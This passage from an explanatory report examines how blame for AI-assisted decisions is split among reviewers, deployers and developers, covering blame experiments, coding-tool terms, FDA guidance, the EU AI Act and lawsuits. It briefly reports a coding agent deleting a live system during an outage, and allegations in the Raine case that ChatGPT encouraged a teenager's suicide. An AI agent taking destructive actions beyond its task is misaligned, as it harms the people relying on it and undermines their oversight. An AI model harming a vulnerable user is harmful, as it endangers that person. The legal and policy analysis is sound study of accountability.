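A decision-maker may also hope that observers will blame the organisation. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested this with a scenario in which a hospital's AI system gave a patient too low a priority and the patient died. The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether a nurse had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the hospital's IT staff who designed the system, the board that commissioned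 it, and the AI system.

All the ratings were almost the same whether the nurse approved each decision ("in the loop") or only supervised ("on the loop"). Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's rating greatly and the ratings of the IT staff and the board less. The AI system's rating stayed effectively the same throughout. These participants did not treat approving and supervising as very different jobs, though policymakers often do. That seems harsh on supervisors, who may have many patients to watch and no reason to look at a particular one.

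The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the design. A well-designed system responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. The increases were modest, and the design explained about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

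This supports part of Madeleine Elish's argument about moral crumple zones. Participants blamed the organisation for a bad system but did not excuse the person who had to use it. Blaming the nurse could be fair, since a nurse might have had time to notice the error. But a bad design usually makes errors harder to catch, and participants do not seem to have taken that into account. A nurse who approves recommendations hoping the hospital will take the blame may therefore be disappointed, though perhaps still better off than after a wrong override.

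### Answering for accuracy

If fear of blame can make people defer, simply making them more accountable could make things worse. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested which kinds of accountability help. They used a simulated flight task with a fallible aid, as in Skitka's earlier work on automation bias. Depending on their group, students were told they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how quickly they responded or how well they kept a symbol on its target. A comparison group did not have to justify anything.

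Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who expected to justify their speed or their tracking did not show the same improvement. The students seem to have paid attention to whatever they would have to defend. They were not professionals and risked only an awkward conversation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when their careers are at stake.

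In a 1999 review of research on accountability in general, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and be more interested in how they decided than in whether they reached a particular answer. It also helps if they do not know the audience's views, because otherwise they tend to say what the audience wants to hear.

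The conditions at naviHealth were almost the reverse, because coordinators knew from their targets what answer managers wanted. Elected judges also know which mistakes voters will notice. Both groups are held accountable for something other than whether their decisions are correct.

One remedy is for deployers to question approvals as closely as overrides. In Kentucky, a judge needed a reason to reject the recommendation but not to accept it. If a supervisor regularly picked some approvals and asked why the person had agreed, following the recommendation would no longer be an easy way to avoid questions. In the invented example, setting the blame at 1 for each kind of error would lower the limit from 71% to 50% without increasing the total of the two penalties. The explanations would need to be specific, since people can recite "the system recommended it" as easily as "flight risk".

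This takes time, and it works only if someone can eventually tell which decisions were wrong. A hospital can often find out whether a scan showed a tumour. A court can learn what released defendants do, but never what the people it kept in jail would have done. So although judges can answer fully for their reasons, the public will only see their mistakes when they release someone they should have jailed.

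## How developers pass responsibility to users

Like decision-makers, a developer can try to avoid blame, using its contracts, labels and interface design to make users responsible for the system's errors before any occur. If someone is harmed, the developer's lawyers can argue in court that the user was at fault. These arrangements are sometimes fair. Some users are better placed than the developer to catch errors, and a company that sells a cheap product on the understanding that customers will check its output may have done what it agreed to do.

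### Terms of service for coding tools

A developer's terms of service affect who pays when something goes wrong, though few people read them. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools. Two researchers read them independently and sorted their clauses by subject, including ownership, liability and the use of customers' data.

The basic bargain was much the same everywhere. The company gives the user whatever rights it has in the output, and the user takes responsibility for whether the output is correct and lawful. The two halves have little to do with each other, because owning a piece of code does not make anyone better at finding its faults. The companies then protect themselves in several ways:

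- **Duty to verify:** OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy. GitHub requires users of its Copilot assistant to ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights.
- **Indemnity:** the user promises to cover the company's losses if somebody else makes a claim against it. Replit asks for this whenever a loss results from someone's use of its platform. Cursor's version covers unauthorised use, legal violations and content the user submits.
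- **Liability cap:** Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.
- **Conditional protection:** OpenAI covers some claims against its business customers, but not if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

An indemnity can protect a developer from claims that a liability cap does not limit. Suppose a small firm uses a coding tool to build a booking system for a clinic, and a fault in the generated code exposes patients' records. The patients never agreed to the tool's terms, so the cap does not bind them and they could sue the tool's developer. But if the firm had agreed to a broad indemnity, the developer could recover from the firm what it paid the patients, plus its own legal fees.

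Treude describes all nine providers as consistently shifting responsibility to users. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, because he quotes nothing from its document, a 2023 service level agreement for a tool that Amazon has since merged into another product. Terms also change quickly. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the Copilot business terms he read now apply only to customers who bought licences before 5 March 2026. The general position has changed little, since GitHub (2026) still holds users "fully responsible" for their use of its service. A study of contracts cannot show how often companies enforce these clauses, and courts will not uphold all of them.

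The terms make sense for a program that suggests the next line of code while a programmer watches, but his main criticism is that they treat everything an agent does as if the user had done it. He suggests distinguishing between starting a task, approving a plan, carrying out a change and releasing it. In the Amazon outage, for example, the engineer had assigned the agent a repair but could not have stopped it from deleting the live system. Under terms that treat delegation as ordinary use, the deletion would still count as the engineer's act.

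### OpenAI's current terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals, who use any output at their "sole risk". Where the law allows, OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, so a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Only businesses have to indemnify OpenAI under these terms.

Under OpenAI's terms, users also may not use output about someone to decide on their housing, insurance or medical care, or in any other way that could affect them legally or materially. A caseworker who pastes a benefit application into a personal account and follows the answer breaks this rule. The rule helps OpenAI if the applicant complains, but it helps the applicant only if the caseworker knows about it or the product enforces it.

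OpenAI's separate agreement for businesses, in a version available in mid-2025, made the customer "solely responsible" for how it used the output and for evaluating the output's accuracy. In a human-in-the-loop decision, the customer is usually the deployer, which will normally tell its staff to check each answer. The duty then falls to an employee who may never have seen the agreement and had no say in the price.

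OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, set out the conditional protection for business customers. It is narrower than Treude's summary suggests, because it covers only claims that output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. It does not cover a hospital whose patient sues over a wrong answer. The protection also lapses if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products, as programmers normally do with generated code.

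OpenAI's section on agents makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agents' actions. OpenAI has a reason to keep this vague, since it cannot know whether a user will ask an agent to book a table or move a company's money. But the vagueness puts the risk on the user, who may learn only after an accident that they should have reviewed more.

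### Decision-support software and the FDA

In American medicine, the law gives developers a reason to make the doctor responsible. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but not the decision-support software that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on which software qualifies. The latest version, dated 29 January, replaced one that was only three weeks old. To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet four criteria:

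1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing their judgement.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

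A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how clearly it presents its reasons. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also remains a device. The exemption therefore depends on a professional judging the recommendations, which replaces some of the work a regulator would otherwise do.

FDA (2026) recommends that developers who want to meet the fourth criterion identify the intended patients and the information the software needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and include study results that let a doctor judge how well it might work for their own patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the current patient. A doctor who had all this would know most of what they need to decide when to defer to the software.

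The FDA does not accept this route for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which it expects time pressure to worsen. Several of its examples show how a small change can bring a program back under its oversight. Each program on the left gives a single recommendation or prediction. Strictly, that fails the third criterion, but the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

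| FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules | FDA would still oversee the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Use of images |

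The line is not always this clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The program in the earlier triage example would probably be a device, because a nurse in an emergency department has to act quickly. nH Predict may be exempt from these rules because the Cures Act separately excludes some administrative software, including some that determines eligibility for health benefits.

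Avoiding device regulation saves a developer time and money. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can go on sale without prior FDA review under the 6 January version of the agency's guidance. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labels and interfaces that support independent clinical judgement.

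This incentive has some good effects. A developer that publishes its test results to avoid regulation gives doctors information that naviHealth never published about nH Predict. But the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, and the FDA does not generally ask for proof that they do it, saying only that some developers may need to test their product with users. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, seeing the system's sources did not stop physicians from abandoning some of their correct answers. A label also cannot stop a hospital from turning an unhurried decision into a rushed one by giving its doctors more patients.

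OpenAI's conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare closely resemble the FDA's criteria. Users should always verify its information and exercise independent judgement "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. OpenAI presumably wrote these conditions with the device rules in mind, but the conditions also leave a doctor who relies mainly on the product with little basis for blaming the company. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which is hard to reconcile with selling a version for use in decisions about patients.

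Telling doctors to verify a program's recommendation does not give them the information they need to check it. The developer of a program for one disease can publish how often the program is wrong and for which patients. Developers of general chatbots can link to sources, but they can hardly supply test results for every question a doctor might ask.

### Warnings and approval prompts

Users are unlikely to carry out duties they don't know about. Treude found that coding tools rarely show users the obligations their terms impose, so a programmer may see them only when creating an account. Companies often print important disclaimers in capital letters, a legal convention that probably doesn't help anyone understand them.

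A warning on the screen is easier to notice, but a general warning may not change users' behavior much, and it did little for the students in Skitka's flight experiment. A notice that a system can make mistakes applies equally to all answers, so it gives the user no reason to check one more carefully than another. The traffic lights in the trial with ChatGPT worked better, probably because they singled out particular recommendations.

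Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first, then guard people against it, and use warnings for whatever danger is left. A developer that knows its program is unreliable for some patients could block it from giving recommendations about them. Only adding a sentence to the manual is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. A warning also does not always protect the developer. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had looked away from the road.

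Approval prompts shift responsibility to users more effectively than warnings do, because they record the user's agreement. A coding agent might ask permission to run a script called "cleanup", showing the programmer only the name and two buttons. To judge the risk, the programmer would have to open the script, work out which database it connects to and find out whether anyone has a backup. If the script erases customers' orders, the log will show only that the programmer pressed "approve". A more useful prompt would state how many records the script will delete and whether anyone can restore them. That prompt takes more work to build, and developers have less reason to do the work if the user takes the blame anyway.

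Sometimes even a good prompt would not be enough. Suppose a programmer can properly review 300 lines of code an hour and an agent writes 3,000 lines a day. Reviewing them all would take ten hours. The programmer can skim the code or use the agent less, but an employer who bought the agent to increase output may not accept less use of it.

Approval prompts do more than shift blame to users. They stop some dangerous commands, although Anthropic's testers approved most such commands, and many users would not want an agent that never asked for approval. Anthropic has also handed most approvals to an automated classifier. A company that valued the prompts mainly as legal protection would have been slower to do that.

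But users still bore the risk after the approvals moved to the company, at least under the Anthropic terms of October 2025 that Treude read. Those terms make users bear the risk of "Actions", which include manipulating software, whether or not anybody approved the particular command. If similar terms still apply, a user could bear the loss from a command that Anthropic's agent proposed and Anthropic's classifier let through.

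### The Raine lawsuit

Developers have also argued in court that a user was to blame. The best-known recent example involves a consumer, so it bears only indirectly on professionals who use decision support, such as doctors and caseworkers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that had encouraged him, and that the company had failed to warn parents about known dangers.

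In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI argued that its terms prohibited his conversations with the chatbot. It also cited the terms under which users must not rely on output as their only source of truth or factual information. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also said ChatGPT had directed him to support more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards.

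The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI says the family quoted Raine's conversations selectively. It has given the court full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account.

The clause about relying on output seems a poor fit for this case because it deals with false information, while the family objects to how the chatbot treated a vulnerable teenager. The misuse argument would be stronger if Raine did deliberately work around the safeguards. But a company that forbids a use and builds safeguards against it has evidently foreseen it, so "unforeseeable" is hard to defend. Lawyers often list every available defence at this stage, so OpenAI's answer shows what it might argue, not necessarily what it expects to win on.

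The case is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless, would not apply to a service. The lawsuits generally also allege negligence, and that claim should not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

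### How developers see their own responsibility

Contracts and court filings reflect what lawyers advise, and the people who build the systems may see responsibility differently. In a 2020 study, Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners accepted limited responsibility for the effects of their work. They placed themselves between the powerful organisations that set their requirements and the users who decide how to use the finished product. They also thought that some systems develop in ways their makers cannot control, much as Matthias argued.

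In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many did not think that doing this was part of their job or within their power. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from components that people can use without knowing what is inside them. An engineer who works this way can easily come to think that the harm a component might do is a problem for whoever made the earlier parts or will use the later ones.

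Both studies are small and rely on what people said about themselves, so they cannot show how common these attitudes are or whether they change what anyone builds. Still, they make it less likely that developers pass on responsibility only as a legal tactic, because many of the people involved seem to believe that it belongs to someone else.

Engineers who disclaim responsibility may be right about themselves, since an engineer who improves an image classifier does not choose which hospitals buy it. But the engineer's employer does, or could, and it can also ask buyers how they plan to use the product. The company therefore bears more responsibility than its engineers individually accept, for the same reason that naviHealth had more to answer for than a coordinator who described herself as a messenger.

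Widder and Nafus would start from each engineer's actual relationships with the people before and after them in the chain, rather than ask the engineer to foresee everything a system might do. In the triage example, an engineer at the software supplier could not have known about this particular patient but, before leaving the confidence score off the screen, could have asked why the developer wanted it there.

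### The developers' best case

Holding users responsible is often more justified than critics of the industry acknowledge, because users choose what a system is for. The same language model can suggest a birthday message or a dose of chemotherapy, and its developer may not know which it is being used for until it receives a complaint. Users also know the setting. A hospital knows how many patients its nurses see and whether a specialist is on call, and it may have good reasons not to share this with a supplier.

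Developers can also argue that customers have accepted the risk in return for a lower price. Suppose that 99% of a chatbot's customers use it for emails and lose an average of $5 a year to its mistakes, while the other 1% use it for engineering calculations and lose an average of $500. The average loss is $9.95, so a developer that had to cover every loss would need to charge everyone about $10 more a year. Email users would pay nearly twice their own losses in extra charges, and the engineers would have less reason to check their calculations or buy a more reliable tool.

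This is a good argument for customers who know the risk and bear the loss themselves. It is much weaker for customers who cannot estimate the risk, and developers seldom publish the figures needed to do so. It also doesn't cover people outside the bargain. The people under the engineer's roof could be hurt if it collapsed, and Frances Walter bore the risk that the forecast about her was wrong, but none of them got the lower price. Similarly, when an organisation deploys a system, the employer gets the lower price and an employee may get the blame.

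The user is also not always the one who can most easily prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that there are good reasons to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a program recommends the same wrong dose to every hospital, the developer can correct it once, while thousands of doctors would each have to notice it. If one hospital uses a program designed for adults on children, the hospital can prevent the error more easily than the developer can. A contract that makes the user responsible for both errors assigns the first to the party less able to prevent it.

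### A test for a fair transfer

The strongest defences of passing responsibility to users assume that users can exercise it. One way to test a particular transfer is to ask whether the user also received the information, time and authority needed to make the decision. That authority includes being able to reject a single recommendation and to stop using the system for some kinds of case.

Earlier cases give quite different results:

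| Transfer | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files citations from a chatbot | Can look up every case | Usually enough | Can delete any citation |
| A programmer approves an agent's 60th command | Sees the command, but perhaps not its effects | Very little for each request | Can refuse, but this may halt the work |
| A doctor uses well-labelled software for a decision that is not urgent | Good, if the tests included similar patients | Depends on the hospital | Usually full |
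| A naviHealth coordinator reviews a patient's stay | Knows the patient, but has no published study of the forecast | Unclear | Can approve care, but may miss a target |

The transfer of responsibility is clearly fair in the lawyer's case but not in the programmer's, even though the programmer may have more formal control than anyone else in the table. A transfer can also be fair for some errors and unfair for others. A doctor can fairly take responsibility for noticing that a program has the wrong age for a patient, but not for noticing an unreported weakness in the program's training data.

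The test works less well for a case such as Raine's, because it depends on whether someone could check a recommendation before acting on it, and his family alleges that the conversations themselves were harmful. A teenager in distress is poorly placed to protect himself from a product that may be making the distress worse, whatever its terms require of him.

A developer that passes the test must still tell its users if it later discovers an error, because their information is then out of date. A fair agreement between a developer and a deployer settles only what they owe each other. An injured patient did not sign it and should not have to work out which of them to ask for an explanation.

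In professional settings, the developer usually has to supply most of the information about the system, while the deployer controls the decision-maker's time and authority. Suppose a developer tells a hospital exactly where its triage program fails, and the hospital still gives each nurse only two minutes per patient. The developer has then fairly passed responsibility for missing those errors to the hospital, but the hospital cannot fairly pass it on to the nurse.

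## How the law divides responsibility

An injured patient's rights come from legislation and court rulings, regardless of what a developer and a hospital have agreed. None of the laws below places all the responsibility on the person who approved the recommendation, but they differ considerably on who should share it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its most demanding rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. Authorities can fine organisations that break these rules, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

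The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A developer can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it in any particular case and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

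The article requires *effective* oversight, so a developer whose own tests showed reviewers missing most errors would find it hard to argue that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual was enough. Awareness of the bias probably does little by itself, as Linda Skitka's flight experiment suggests.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. In the earlier triage example, the supplier did not pass on another hospital's report of a similar error. Under this rule, that hospital would probably have had to tell a regulator too, so the supplier's failure to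 share the report would have mattered less.

Article 14 covers information about the system and Article 26 covers authority, which together are most of what a decision-maker needs. Neither explicitly mentions time, though "support" could include it, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital that gave its nurses two minutes per patient could cite that freedom. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively in two minutes, which seems the stronger argument.

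The Act places all these duties on organisations rather than on the human overseer, in line with the argument for holding developers and deployers responsible. But it still relies on a human reviewer as a safeguard, and Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. They therefore require less evidence than Ben Green would demand.

### Logs and explanations

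The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

The EU AI Act requires only remote biometric identification systems to record who verified a result. The log of a triage or benefits program could apparently comply without showing who approved a recommendation, how long they looked at it or what was on their screen. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs limited to system events are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

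Deployers that use one of the listed high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide the explanation. It may not know why the system produced its answer, but it should at least be able to explain how much weight its staff gave to that answer. This is partly meant to discourage caseworkers from approving a refusal without reading the file.

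### The delay to the high-risk rules

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

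For systems already in use, the delay could last much longer. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use a 2026 hiring program indefinitely if nobody redesigned it. Developers update software often, so many systems will presumably lose this exemption, after disputes over which changes are significant.

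The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. The right to an explanation kept its original starting date of August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

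### Strict liability for software

Compensation falls under a separate European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. Member states must write the directive into their own law and may not make it stricter or more lenient, with a few exceptions.

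Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. In the American lawsuits against OpenAI, it is still undecided whether ChatGPT is a product, and the company argues that it is a service.

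Two recitals in the European Union's directive address arguments that developers often make. Recitals explain a directive's reasoning and guide courts, but are not rules themselves. Under one, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a product's foreseeable use includes mistakes that people make through lack of concentration. A notice that the system may be wrong is therefore a poor defence, and a court could well treat automation bias as a foreseeable lapse of this kind. Under the other, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a product that it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. Andreas Matthias would have thought it unjust to blame the manufacturer for this harm, but the directive requires it to pay compensation without assigning blame.

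A developer is exempt from liability if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Some victims may therefore receive nothing from the developer, though member states can restrict this defence and set up compensation funds.

Under the directive, a developer also cannot reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming the doctor who approved the recommendation. If the patient proves that the program was defective and helped to cause the injury, another person's mistake does not reduce the compensation the developer owes. Only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can do that. National law may still let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital.

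A developer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap in its terms of service would not apply to a claim that the directive covers. But the ban protects only the injured person, so the developer can still try to pass the cost on to a hospital through an indemnity. A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a program and puts it into service, for example by adapting software designed for adults so that it can be used to treat children.

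Under the directive, software is a product but information is not, so a developer sued by a patient harmed by bad advice might argue that the recommendation was only wrong information. The recitals list media files and e-books as examples of what is excluded. A program that calculates a recommendation from a patient's records seems quite different from an e-book, and it would be odd to cover medical software but not its output. The courts will still have to decide whether the exclusion applies to such recommendations.

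The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, though their heirs or insurers may take over the claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work, or data used for work even in part. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count on their own, which excludes most wrong decisions about loans, benefits and jobs. If Frances Walter had lived in the EU, she might have claimed for an injury that got worse because her care ended too soon, but probably not for the savings she spent on the care itself.

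### Proving a defect

A patient usually has no idea how a program works, so the directive makes it easier to prove a claim:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can require the developer to compile new documents and to present complicated material in an understandable form.
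2. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for instance because the system uses machine learning, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is *likely*. The court then presumes the rest.

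The developer can try to rebut each presumption, but the presumptions are still close to the presumption of defect that Martin Hilbert proposed. They would have helped the Houston teachers with their secret scores if the directive covered their kind of loss.

According to the recitals, the directive's presumption for broken safety rules applies when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. A developer that ignored the logging requirement in Article 12 of the AI Act would therefore make claims against it easier to win. But Article 12 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a patient harmed by a triage program before then could use missing logs to trigger the presumption only if another law required them.

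The time limits for suing are also much longer than the minimum period for keeping logs. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which should be longer for medical software. Even so, a patient who sues after two years might find that the logs no longer exist. The court could hardly punish the developer for withholding them, because a developer has to disclose only the evidence it still has.

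### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have covered claims against deployers and some claims for discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

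A patient who wants to sue a hospital for giving its staff too little time must rely on national law, and so must most people who lose a job or a benefit because someone used AI carelessly. EU law now makes it easier to sue the developer than the deployer. That is sensible when the harm comes from an error in a program's training data, but less sensible when it comes from a missed error that any nurse would have caught with another five minutes.

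### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company can apparently avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. UnitedHealth and naviHealth have said much the same about physicians.

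The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would be unable to get her score explained. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had worked it out. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

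Scoring of that kind is prohibited in principle, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The law allows it only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to contest the result and get a human to intervene. The CJEU left a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a later case about a credit agency, the CJEU held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

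The ruling treats a score as a decision when it strongly influences the outcome, regardless of who gives final approval. This concedes a lot to critics who say that human approval can be a formality. But the ruling depends heavily on the facts of the case. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding.

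The court did not specify how often a recipient must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement does not prove that a bank relies on the score, because a careful bank making its own judgment would agree with an accurate score most of the time. Better evidence would be what the bank does when the score conflicts with everything else in the file. The case also concerned a separate company whose scores affected contracts, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning applies to a hospital or welfare office that runs its own program.

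### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

The law prevents everyone in the chain, including the developer and the doctor who followed the recommendation, from blaming the program. It therefore rules out the argument that nobody is legally responsible because the machine acted independently, but it does not favour any particular person or company. A developer that cannot blame its program has more reason to blame the doctor for missing the error, so the law does nothing to prevent moral crumple zones, in which people are blamed for the failures of systems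 they had little control over.

Its practical effect may be small, because few defendants would have relied on the program's autonomy alone. A developer may still be able to make nearly the same argument by claiming that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the system would do. Judges will have to separate that permitted argument from the forbidden one. Hilbert's distinction between foreseeing an exact output and foreseeing a kind of harm could help them.

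### *Mobley v. Workday*

US federal discrimination law offers another way to try to hold the developer responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

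Workday answered that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. But the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of its customers. He alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Ordinary office software would not make its developer an agent, because an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants is still doing the sorting. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

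Like the SCHUFA ruling, this reasoning depends on what the software does rather than on who formally decides. It also divides responsibility between the developer and the employer, since an employer remains liable when it uses an agent. A developer could respond by giving employers more control over the criteria, which would weaken the claim that they had delegated anything. That might be an improvement if employers used the control, but it might only shift blame to them if they accepted the default settings.

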